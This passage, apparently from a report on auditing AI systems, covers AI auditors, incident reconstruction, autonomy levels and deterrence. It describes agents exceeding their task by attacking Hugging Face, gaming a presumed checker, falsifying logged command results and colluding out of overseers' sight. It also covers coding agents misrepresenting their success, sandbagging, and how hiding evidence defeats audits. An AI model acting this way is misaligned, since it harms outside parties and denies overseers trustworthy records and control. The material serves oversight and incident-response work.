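The comparison group had only 25 cases. If the true failure rate without a reply were also 12 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures in that group would be about 4 per cent. Krishnan also made every case borderline, so the auditor would probably change its mind less often in ordinary work.

He suggests a rule to prevent this. If the auditor first objects that a required fact has no support, the final verdict can't become "compliant" until the actor supplies evidence for that fact, or the auditor drops the requirement and explains why. For alert 20417, a reviewer who wrote "nothing shows that she was in Portugal" could change the verdict after seeing a boarding pass, but not after reading a more persuasive paragraph about travel. Krishnan worries that the rule is too strict, because a new analysis of the same facts is sometimes a good reason to change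 a verdict.

The auditor should read the system's reasoning, but only after recording a first verdict. In METR's 2025 tests, hiding the agents' reasoning had little effect on the detection of reward hacking, which leaves traces in the code, but it made sandbagging harder to detect. A wrongly closed alert is probably more like sandbagging, because it looks like any other closed alert.

### Twenty attacks among 90,000 closures

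Suppose an AI auditor recognises 90 per cent of missed attacks and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of harmless closures. If 20 of a month's 90,000 closures hide attacks, it will raise

20 × 0.9 = 18 true flags

89,980 × 0.02 ≈ 1,800 false flags

Only one flag in a hundred will be right, even though the auditor is rarely wrong about any given closure, because there are 4,499 harmless closures for every attack. For half the flags to be right, the auditor could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless closure in 5,000.

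The same auditor would be much more useful where failures are common. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In about 2 per cent of them, an agent seriously misrepresented its success, for example by announcing that it had converted all the tests after deleting one that it couldn't convert. The table applies the same 90 and 2 per cent to three sets of records:

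| Records | Total | Real failures | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All closures | 90,000 | 20 | 18 | 1,800 | 1% |
| High-risk closures | 3,000 | 15 | about 14 | 60 | 18% |
| Coding sessions | 8,600 | 172 | 155 | 169 | 48% |

Rarity also makes it harder to estimate how common misconduct is, which is the use Hall and Thompson recommend. The auditor can subtract the expected number of false flags from the total, but has to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the company believes the rate is 2.1 per cent when it is really 2.0, it will expect about 1,890 false flags. There are only 1,818 flags in total, so the estimated number of attacks will be negative. For the coding sessions, the same mistake would hardly change the estimate.

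### Dividing the work between AI and people

AI companies already combine AI and human review for their internal agents. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which a model reads records of finished work and people judge what it flags. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that OpenAI uses a model to check about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic, while people at Anthropic review roughly thirty summaries a week.

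GitHub's security researchers use a similar method to find software vulnerabilities. In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026), Peter Stöckli explains that a person checks every AI finding before it goes to the software's maintainers, and that each report includes a working demonstration of the fault. The 95 per cent fix rate he gives suggests that the reports are good, but it doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities the AI and the researchers both missed. Closed alerts are also harder to check, because nobody can rerun a past intrusion to demonstrate it.

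For the security system, an AI auditor could read all 90,000 closures and pass its 1,818 flags to human reviewers. At ten minutes each, the flags would take 303 hours to review, or about full-time work for two people, whereas reading every closure would require a hundred people. If the reviewers recognise 80 per cent of the flagged attacks and mistake 2 per cent of the flagged harmless closures for attacks, they will pass on about 14 attacks and 36 harmless closures. Forensic work on those 50, at half a day each, would take another 200 hours.

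This would find 14 of the 20 attacks, far more than a random sample could, but the result depends on the assumed error rates. If 5 per cent of harmless closures raised false alarms, as in METR's tests, reviewers would have about 4,500 of them to read, which would take 750 hours.

The reviewers may also get worse, because after 99 false alarms it's tempting to dismiss the hundredth flag too. Voss, a blogger, describes this problem in hospitals, where by his figures 85 to 99 per cent of patient monitor alarms are false or need no action, and nurses stop responding. Planted cases, which measure reviewers' performance, also help with this problem by making attacks less rare. If the company adds 100 planted attacks to the 1,818 flags, about 6 per cent of the files will contain a real or planted attack instead of 1 per cent.

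Reviewers who know that the AI auditor flagged a closure may defer to it, just as they might defer to the security system. So the company should mix in some closures that the AI auditor didn't flag, and withhold the AI auditor's comments until the reviewer has decided. It should also test the AI auditor on the planted cases, because a random sample of unflagged closures would almost never show what the AI auditor is missing. Only two of the roughly 88,000 unflagged closures hide attacks.

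The AI auditor should preferably be a different model from the one that closes the alerts, since the same model would probably miss the same attacks again. Models may also grade other models from the same company too leniently, a possibility Hall and Thompson have only begun to study.

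## Reconstructing what happened after a serious failure

The analyst who reopened alert 20417 on 14 September knew that an intruder had reached the backup server. She didn't know what else the intruder had done in the previous six days, or whether the system had closed other alerts about the same account. The decision was certainly wrong, and she had to find out how it happened, how far the damage went and who needed to know.

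The order of the work matters, because restarting or cleaning a machine too early destroys evidence:

1. Preserve the records before anything restarts.
2. Put the events on a common timeline.
3. Join records from different writers.
4. Separate what the evidence shows from what the investigators infer.
5. Find the cause.
6. Search for other cases of the same failure.
7. Notify the people affected, as soon as a warning would help them.

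### The Hugging Face breach and its investigators

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The agents were meant to work alone, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal server, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

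In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out the terms of their outside investigation at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety research groups.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, although agents had used similar message boards since May and compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July |
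| Questions | Seven, about the models, their instructions, actions, reasoning, concealment and collaboration, and the benchmark's part in the incident |
| Excluded | Origins in training, any wider pattern, OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI's own investigation |
| Access | Six days on site over three visits, conversations with nine researchers, and data on request, but no use of the model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents |
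| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning |
| Money | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |

They found that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours, agents worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they believed a checker would read their records and fail them for cheating. They spent days looking for ways to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scoring. OpenAI ran no such checker, so the flags alone would have passed. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did so.

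Commenters on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong objected that a report isn't independent if its subject can redact it and refuse the next visit. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the gaps they marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their editing and redaction decisions.

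The objection is weaker on the question of what the agents did, because OpenAI twice invited the investigators back after they had pointed out gaps in the data in their drafts. It is stronger on why OpenAI failed to notice, because that question was outside the investigation's scope and the main account of it comes from OpenAI.

### Preserving the evidence

Reinstalling the backup server is the quickest way to remove an intruder, but it also erases the traces of what the intruder opened. Before reinstalling it, the company should copy the server's memory and disks, stop all automatic deletion of logs, and ask the identity and network teams for their records. The company should also keep prompt 12 and the exact model version, even if it stops using them that morning.

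OpenAI had a chance to do this before the breach. On 5 July, heavy agent activity brought down the internal server. OpenAI took the server offline and, according to its technical report, preserved the storage. But it told the investigators that the switch to a fresh server on 6 July had erased the messages. Both statements can be true if a copy of the old storage exists. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch.

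OpenAI copied the new server's messages on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but can't rule it out. Daily copies to a machine that the agents couldn't reach would have removed most of that doubt.

OpenAI also encrypted the main model and blocked even its own researchers from accessing it. That was a sensible way to contain the model, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning any of the model's decisions.

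### One timeline from several clocks

Investigators should convert all timestamps to one time zone and measure how far each clock is off. The security system closed alert 20417 23 seconds after receiving it. If the ticket system's clock ran 30 seconds slow, the closure would appear to come before the alert.

The OpenAI transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example in a dated web response, and spaced the entries between two such moments evenly:

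tᵢ = t₀ + (i ÷ n) × (t₁ − t₀)

Here t₀ and t₁ are the two known times, n is the number of steps between them, and i is the position of the entry. If an agent saw the times 14:00 and 14:20, 40 steps apart, the tenth step would be at 14:05.

The method for estimating unknown times was tested by hiding known times one by one and estimating each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes of the true time. The method is less accurate where an agent rarely saw a clock, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off. It is therefore uncertain which agents were first to falsify their records.

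A timeline also has to define its events. OpenAI dates the first message on the new server to 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues date the main board's first message to about 23:00. The agent that started the board had spent seven hours creating test folders before it used a folder name to ask for help. The times probably differ because OpenAI counted the first test folder as the first message, while Wijk and colleagues counted the first request for help.

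### Joining records from different writers

On their first visit, the investigators received about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, so nobody could tell what the search had missed.

The message board was a separate record of the same agents, so the investigators could use it to check how complete the transcripts were. On their second visit, they searched the transcripts for the agents that had written 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, and found a match for only three of the messages. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

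For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it selected with a simple search for any agent that had used the board. The investigators already had some of them. This time they sampled 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 and the probable writer of another six. They concluded that the agents in their final set of about 1,300 transcripts had produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because if 99 of 100 sampled messages came from these agents, their true share could be as low as about 94.5%.

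The investigators learned only on their third visit, with the larger set, that agents had falsified some of the recorded results of their own commands. They found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. In one test, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the record shows "SPOOFTEST" and no pause. All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments, though they acknowledge that better forgeries would have been harder to notice.

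OpenAI's report, by contrast, says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may differ over what counts as affecting a log. If a tool returns a false result, the log can record it accurately and still mislead the reader. An auditor therefore needs a second record of what the computer did, like the list of programs that exposed the false test results in the Hearsay study.

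OpenAI and Hugging Face had to compare records to identify who had attacked Hugging Face, because neither company's own logs were enough. On 20 July, OpenAI's security staff found Hugging Face credentials in files preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also seen the same account and the name of OpenAI's server.

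### What the evidence shows

Investigators should label each claim with the kind of evidence behind it, because a confident narrative makes everything look equally certain. The claims about the Hugging Face breach vary widely:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files | Count from the preserved board |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | An AI model's classification of the transcripts |
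| They mainly wanted to understand the scoring | Inference from their written reasoning |
| No critical step is missing between 26 June and 6 July | OpenAI's word |
| Something outside the agents stopped many of them at about 01:30 on 12 July | A guess from the simultaneous endings |

The motive is the most disputed of these. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Fortune (2026), reporting on Hugging Face's account, also describes agents looking for answers in the company's datasets. Wijk and colleagues' explanation is probably better, because they had the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and many of those agents already considered their tasks impossible. But it depends on text that models wrote about themselves, and mostly on another model's reading of that text.

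Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read in six days. The three had the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, search the full set for twelve kinds of behaviour, then checked selected passages themselves. Their free use of OpenAI's models was worth roughly $300 per transcript, counting all their experiments.

The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators had no time to read much of the results from some searches. It left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and, in another analysis, invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to accept an agent's point of view, and it had a conflict of interest because GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. The investigators didn't catch it lying but aren't confident that they would have. Giving a random sample of the transcripts to another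 company's model would have been a useful check.

Wijk and colleagues also couldn't establish whether the agents would have succeeded in cheating, or whether any had deleted evidence without leaving a trace.

### Finding the cause

A serious failure usually has several causes, and investigators can test each by asking whether the failure would still have happened without it. For example, they can rerun the decision on alert 20417 without the calendar entry. They should also ask why the head of security waived the test of prompt 12, and why nobody noticed the intruder for six days.

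Impossible tasks were probably one cause of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of all the tasks but 93 per cent of those discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. But neither finding shows what the same agents would have done with solvable tasks.

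Training was probably another cause. OpenAI's reviews found that one of the training runs behind the main model had sometimes rewarded it for exploiting its environment, and that this behaviour had become more common as the run went on. In an experiment after the incident, OpenAI added the instructions and software it uses in a commercial product, and attempts to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. This result is preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its research models.

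These causes explain why the agents attacked, but not why they had time to. An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and the board but advised that the run could continue. After the outage in early July, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the new board appeared the next day.

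Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says some of them could have triggered an earlier response, "with the benefit of hindsight". The responders on 27 June had already identified both the evaluation and the board, so they had the main facts at the time, even though hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. According to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or its significance.

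### Other cases

Once investigators know the cause, they should look for the same failure elsewhere. After alert 20417, the company should run three searches, because each can find cases that the others miss. It should pull the other alerts that the system closed on calendar evidence alone, search every log for the intruder's address and device, and recheck all the login alerts that the system closed while the test was waived.

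OpenAI used models to review the reasoning and actions from millions of earlier runs. It found that an agent first wrote a file to the internal server on 20 April. In an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked outside parties.

A search can come up clean because it was too general. In the OpenAI transcripts, a general search for deception missed the falsified command results. The investigators found them by following up on what the search did return, and then added a search for tampering with transcripts.

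Companies would need fewer of these retrospective searches if they recorded incidents as they occurred. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically. It also wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the findings.

### Notifying those affected

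OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the breach on 17 July, as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. It made contact again on 20 July to have the credentials replaced, before it had established that its own agents were involved. Hugging Face's reply supplied the missing evidence. If OpenAI had waited for a complete explanation before asking, the credentials would have stayed in use for longer and the explanation would have come later.

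For alert 20417, the company should phone the accountant, since an intruder with her password may be reading her email. It should also tell the owners of the data on the backup server, and the security system's vendor, whose other customers may have the same problem.

Early notices will contain mistakes. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recommends dated corrections, so readers can see what an organisation knew at each point and what changed. For example, OpenAI later added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services.

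### How long failures went unnoticed

In three incidents from 2026, organisations learned of a failure in different ways. One involved an agent at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and another involved Services Australia, which pays government benefits.

| Organisation | Interval | What it measures | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Less than an hour | From detecting the activity to containing it | Unusual network traffic |
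| OpenAI | 4 days | From Hugging Face's disclosure to recognising its own agents' likely role | Matching credentials, server name and outside account |
| Services Australia | 84 days | From access on 18 June to learning of it on 10 September | A notification |

Only the Australian figure is a detection lag, meaning the time from the start of a failure to its discovery. The institute's hour is the time it took to respond after detecting the traffic, and excludes any time the agent was active before detection.

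How long OpenAI took to identify the agents as its own depends on what counts as the start of the failure. The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face on 11 July, nine days before OpenAI identified them. Counting from the first message between agents on 12 May, the lag was 69 days. Hugging Face, which had the affected machines, cut off the agents' access on 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew whose they were.

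### What routine audits can copy

Auditors should therefore collect records from the people and systems affected by the AI's actions, even when nothing seems wrong. For the security system, they should compare a sample of closed login alerts with the backup server's own access log and ask staff whether they recognise the logins. If the company's agents use outside services, the company should also give those services an address for reporting suspicious activity.

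The records have to show whose agent acted. Many of OpenAI's research runs shared one set of credentials for the internal server, which made it harder to tell the agents apart. On 13 July, 19 of the agents solved this themselves by publishing cryptographic keys and starting to sign their messages. A company should give each run its own credentials from the start and record which model, task and person in charge they belong to. Outside services need only see the company's name and a run number, which the company can look up when someone complains.

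Finally, the records must still exist when someone asks for them. On 20 July, the first file that an agent had written to OpenAI's server was 91 days old, so a log with a 90-day limit would already have deleted its entry. Collecting the evidence takes time as well. The investigators received their nearly complete set of transcripts on 15 August, 38 days after the main board's first message. A company that faced both this delay and the Australian lag would need to keep its records for at least

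84 + 38 = 122 days

The six-month legal minimum for high-risk systems would cover a lag of 84 days, but that is only the longest lag among these three incidents. A company that bases its retention period on how long an intruder could go unnoticed should add the time it needs to collect the records.

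## Using audits to set the limits of autonomy

How long a fault lasts depends partly on how often the system is audited. Suppose a new prompt makes the security system wrongly close six alerts a day. If audits happen every T days and the fault begins at a random time, the next audit is on average T/2 days away. If that audit misses the fault, the system keeps wrongly closing alerts for another T days until the following audit.

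If each audit finds the fault with probability d, it takes 1/d audits on average, and every audit after the first adds a full interval. The average exposure is therefore

T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

| Audits | Chance of finding the fault | Average exposure | Wrong closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 100% | 15 days | 90 |
| Monthly | 50% | 45 days | 270 |
| Weekly | 100% | 3.5 days | 21 |
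| Weekly | 50% | 10.5 days | 63 |

A weekly audit that misses the fault half the time gives a shorter average exposure than a perfect monthly one. But four audits usually cost more than one, so a fairer comparison keeps the amount of reading the same. Suppose reviewers read 900 random closures a month and recognise every wrong one they see. With six wrong closures in every 3,000, or 0.2 per cent, a single monthly batch has an 84 per cent chance of including one, and the average exposure is 21 days. If they read 210 a week instead, each batch has only a 34 per cent chance, but the average exposure falls to 17 days. Reading 30 a day also gives about 17 days. To shorten the exposure much further, the company has to read more closures or select ones that are more likely to be wrong.

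These figures make the longer intervals look slightly better than they are, because the first sample after a fault begins also includes alerts closed before it began. They also leave out the time it takes to fix the fault. If a finding takes two weeks to reach someone who can change the prompt, the system will wrongly close another 84 alerts in the meantime.

### Proof tests in factories

Engineers who look after emergency valves have a similar problem. A shutdown valve may stay open for years, and nobody knows it has jammed until there is an emergency, so they test it at fixed intervals. Under IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, the average probability that such a device fails when needed is roughly

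λT/2

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures and T is the time between tests. The T/2 is the same average wait as for an audit that always finds the fault.

The UK Health and Safety Executive's *Partial Proof Testing Example* uses made-up numbers for a valve that has 0.016 dangerous failures a year. With a full test every four years, the average probability that the valve fails when needed is 0.016 × 4 ÷ 2 = 0.032. Adding a simpler test every three months, which can reveal just over half of the failures, reduces it to 0.015. Even if engineers ran the simpler test every hour, the probability would fall only to 0.014, because that test can't reveal the other failures.

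This exposes a weakness in T(1/d − 1/2), which assumes that every audit has a fresh chance of finding the fault. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, treat faults that a test can never reveal separately, since these may stay hidden until a complete overhaul or an emergency. Reviewers who believe that a calendar entry explains a foreign login will miss the same attacks every week. Suppose weekly audits always find 80 per cent of faults and never find the other 20 per cent, which come to light only in a yearly forensic review. The average exposure is then

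0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 182.5 ≈ 39 days

The simpler formula gives about five days when d = 0.8. A company in this position would gain far more from having different people do a second deep review each year than from extra weekly audits.

The comparison with valves is limited because HSE's formula applies only where emergencies are much rarer than tests. The security system gets an alert every half minute, so a fault does damage long before any audit. The company has to decide how many wrong closures it can tolerate and calculate the audit frequency from that number. If it will accept an average of 30 and its audits find the fault half the time, it needs an audit about every three days. According to Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?*, IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, similarly requires engineers to derive the test frequency from the calculated failure probability.

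### A ladder of authority

Finding the fault sooner helps only if the company then changes what the system may do. One way to do this is to move the system between four levels of autonomy. The thresholds below are examples, since no standard sets them, and each percentage is an upper limit at 95 per cent confidence.

| Level | Audit result needed to reach it | Who approves the move up | Finding that moves the system down |
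|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend: an analyst makes every decision | Complete records and tested rules | Head of security | Lost or altered records; the company switches the system off |
| Act after approval | Fewer than 5% of recommendations wrong | Head of security | Analysts reject one recommendation in ten |
| Act with full review: an analyst checks every action within a day | Fewer than 1% wrong | Risk committee | Two wrong actions in a sample of 299, or any action outside the system's permissions |
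| Act with sampled review | Fewer than 0.1% wrong, and reviewers caught 90 of 100 planted attacks | Risk committee | The same, or an overdue audit |

The committee should base its decision on a report from an auditor whom the security team neither chose nor pays. The duty engineer should be able to reduce the system's autonomy at any hour without the committee's approval, because an unnecessary reduction uses up some hours of analysts' time, while a late one may mean losing a server.

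The company can't count analysts' approvals as evidence for giving the system more autonomy, because the analysts have already seen the system's recommendation. The auditor needs a separate sample of cases that reviewers judge without seeing the recommendation.

A single wrong closure is a poor reason for an automatic demotion. If 0.1 per cent of closures are wrong, a sample of 299 has a 26 per cent chance of including at least one wrong closure, so a system that met the standard would lose its authority about one month in four. The chance of including two or more is less than 4 per cent, but it rises to about 80 per cent if the true rate is 1 per cent. One wrong closure should still lead to a search for similar cases, and the results of that search may justify a demotion by themselves.

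### Closing alerts and isolating machines

The system needs a separate level of autonomy for each type of action it can take, because closing a thousand alerts correctly is no evidence that it isolates the right machines.

Full review is the hard step for closures. Checking all 3,000 a day would take 500 hours, so the company has to promote one type of alert at a time. A type that produces 150 alerts a day takes 25 hours a day to review. After 20 days the company has checked 3,000 closures, about enough to support the 0.1 per cent limit if none was wrong. It can then move this type to sampled review and start on the next. The roughly 100 high-risk closures a day could stay under full review permanently, which would take about 17 hours a day.

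Reviewing all 30 isolations a day takes only five hours, so the company has little reason ever to move to sampling. A wrong isolation is also quick to notice and reverse, so it is reasonable to let the system isolate ordinary laptops without approval fairly early. Servers on the protected list should stay at "act after approval" however good the results are, because even ten minutes without the payroll or mail server can be expensive.

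### Suspending and restoring authority

Stopping the system from closing any alerts after alert 20417 would have given analysts 500 extra hours of work a day, which they would probably have rushed. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), an article that applies the law of agency to AI, makes the general point that switching off an agent can be too costly or impractical when important work depends on it.

A narrower suspension is often enough. The company could withdraw only the permission to close alerts on calendar evidence alone, which would affect about 200 alerts a month, or just over an hour of work a day. To do this, the company needs permissions that it can withdraw one by one, and it should practise withdrawing them before it has to.

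Restoring the permission should take longer than removing it. The security team has to find and fix the cause and look for other cases, and the auditor then needs a new sample from the repaired version. Clean samples from before the failure don't count, because they came from a version that had the fault. The system should return with one level less autonomy than before, and someone outside the team that made the repair should approve this.

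The company should set a new model's autonomy from scratch, even if nothing has gone wrong, because the earlier audits tested its predecessor. It can start the new model at "recommend" while the old one keeps working, and give both the same alerts. If the models disagree on 2 per cent of alerts, analysts will have 60 a day to read, which takes ten hours. They should also read a random sample of the alerts on which the models agree. This works only if the provider keeps the old model available long enough, so the company's contract should require the provider to give notice before withdrawing a model.

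### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Reducing a system's autonomy after a failure comes too late if the system can do its worst damage in minutes. On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars through 45 minutes of faulty automated trading. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled.

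Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the function that signalled to this code that an order was complete, but didn't retest the code. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on only seven of the router's eight servers. The new software reused a switch that still turned on the old code on the eighth server, so on 1 August that server filled the same orders repeatedly, turning 212 small orders into 4 million trades.

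Senior staff at Knight saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the firm hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Engineers then removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code there too.

The SEC already had a rule against this, Rule 15c3-5. As printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), it requires brokers to set financial exposure limits in advance and to have controls that reject duplicate orders and any order that would exceed those limits. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of the financial limits, review all its controls at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify them. SEC staff add that the controls must cover all orders, whether a person or a computer enters them.

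In its reviews, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Nobody asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one trading desk used leftover test data. It fixed the problem at that desk but didn't check whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

Some brokers still fail to document their yearly review properly. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, lists failures such as keeping no inventory of the controls reviewed. It also recommends "hard" blocks that stop an order before it reaches the market.

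The security system needs similar blocks. The network controller could refuse an eleventh isolation within an hour unless the duty engineer approves more. At 30 isolations a day the system would rarely reach this limit, and a fault that made every machine look infected would disconnect ten machines instead of the whole company. The limit would also delay the response to a real attack that spreads quickly, so an engineer has to be on call. A filter that would suppress more than 50 alerts could need approval as well.

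The limit has to be in the controller, where neither the security system nor its vendor can raise it. At least once a year, and after every major change, the auditor should try to exceed it on test machines and look for ways around it. The review should start from the worst the system could do in an hour. Knight instead started from its list of controls, which didn't include the one it needed.

### Can the threat of an audit deter?

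Audits might also prevent some failures by making people or systems expect to get caught. In the simplest model, breaking a rule doesn't pay if

a × d × S > G

where a is the probability of an audit, d the probability that the audit detects the violation, S the sanction and G the gain. Suppose a security team saves 20,000 dollars a year by skipping its weekly reviews. If there is a 25 per cent chance of an audit, and an audit has an 80 per cent chance of noticing, the sanction has to exceed 100,000 dollars. If the chance of an audit falls to 5 per cent, it has to exceed 500,000.

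The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that heavier sanctions can make up for rarer inspections. With people, this has a limit, because nobody can pay a fine larger than everything they own.

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested the effect of more frequent audits on people in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. The government normally audited about 4 per cent of such projects. Officials in a randomly chosen group of villages learned before construction began that an audit was certain. Afterwards, engineers dug samples out of the roads, estimated what each road had cost, and compared this with what the village said it had spent.

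J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by a network of development researchers, reports that missing spending fell from 27.7 to 19.2 per cent, although the auditors came from an agency that people often considered corrupt. This is good evidence that audits can deter corruption, but missing spending fell by less than a third when the probability of an audit rose 25-fold.

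The other two factors in the formula probably explain why. Most of the auditors' findings were about procedure and wouldn't have proved a crime, so d was low. Prosecutions were rare, and the main sanction was having the results read out at a village meeting. Officials also gave more of the paid jobs to their relatives when they expected an audit, which suggests that some switched to a kind of favouritism the auditors were less likely to punish. A security team that knows the auditor counts late reviews may likewise finish every review on time but do the reviews badly.

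### Agents that can hide what they did

An AI developer seems to have an advantage over Becker's governments because it writes the objective that an agent learns in training and can make the sanction as large as it likes. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) examines how far this advantage extends. It is a theoretical working paper that has not been peer reviewed and contains no experiment.

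In one model, an agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and decides how much effort to put into hiding the unauthorised one. It knows the odds of an audit and picks the option with the best expected outcome for itself. The developer commits to using a lottery to select runs for audit. Rare random audits deter every type of agent, provided the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't find out beforehand whether an audit is coming, and the sanction can exceed the reward for the task.

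When agents can gain more from breaking the rule than they lose by erasing the evidence, no sanction and no frequency of audits will deter every type of agent. In the simple formula, erasing the evidence makes d zero, so a × d × S is also zero, however large a and S are. Auditing more often can backfire, because agents that still break the rule put more effort into hiding it, and auditors may catch a smaller share of them. If audits are very rare, an agent that can learn when they happen will follow the rule only then.

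The developer can still protect the evidence, make hiding it harder, or reduce the gain from cheating, for example by giving credit for stopping. Suppose a task is worth one point and has no legitimate solution. An agent that cheats has a 10 per cent chance of keeping the point, so cheating earns 0.1 points on average. That is better than stopping if stopping earns nothing, but worse if the agent gets 0.3 points for reporting that it can't do the task. The credit can't be too large, though, because at 0.3 points an agent with a 20 per cent chance of solving a hard task honestly would also do better on average by giving up.

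Gans and Holden apply this to the Hugging Face breach. In their reading, the evidence of the main violation survived, so erasure wasn't the problem. The agents expected to lose at most the credit for their task, which mattered little because the task was probably impossible anyway. They also expected the scoring check to be fixed in advance, which made it worth studying.

### Rare and severe, or frequent and mild?

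An experiment on small models gives evidence against rare, severe audits. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models against an imperfect automatic grader, which the models learned to exploit. Random audits replaced some of this grader's scores with a better grader's and fined answers that had exploited the weaker one. The researchers kept the average fine constant by pairing a 2 per cent chance of an audit with a fine of 50, and a 20 per cent chance with a fine of 5.

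Other AI models then compared the trained models' answers with their answers from before this training. With no audits, the trained model's answer won 66.6 per cent of the time. Rare severe audits raised this only to 67.2 per cent, while frequent mild ones raised it to 71.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the training process, in which a few very large fines outweigh everything else the model could learn from.

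Gans and Holden assume agents that know the odds exactly, whereas these models had to learn them from experience, so the result doesn't refute their argument. But real models also learn from experience, so a developer probably shouldn't rely on a severe but very rare sanction. The tested models had only one to two billion parameters, and larger ones may learn differently.

People may need reminders too. Olken arranged an early round of audits while the roads were being built to show that the threat was real. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), another theoretical paper, reaches a similar conclusion about agents that watch others break rules for days without consequences.

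### Who is being deterred?

Wang and colleagues applied their sanctions during training, but the deployed model that closed alert 20417 doesn't learn from the audit report unless someone uses the findings to retrain it. Taking away the model's permission protects the company, but it punishes the model only if training gave it some reason to prefer keeping the permission. *Governing AI Agents* warns that AI agents may not have the interests that make penalties work on people. In the version since published in a law review, Kolt (2026) also doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents whose decisions are fast and hard to interpret.

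The team that operates the system is easier to deter, because it can lose the time that automation saved and its managers can lose their bonuses. Deterring the developer may matter most, because only the developer can change the model for every customer. A customer can require a refund when an audit finds that the system acted outside its permissions, but a single refund may be too small to affect how a large AI company trains its models.

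Fines have the same weakness. Knight paid 12 million dollars to settle the case (SEC, 2013), less than 3 per cent of what it had already lost. If the risk of the trading loss hadn't made the firm careful, the fine was unlikely to change it. Deterrence also does little against mistakes that nobody chose to make, and nobody at Knight gained by leaving old code on a server. Most wrongly closed alerts are probably mistakes of this kind.

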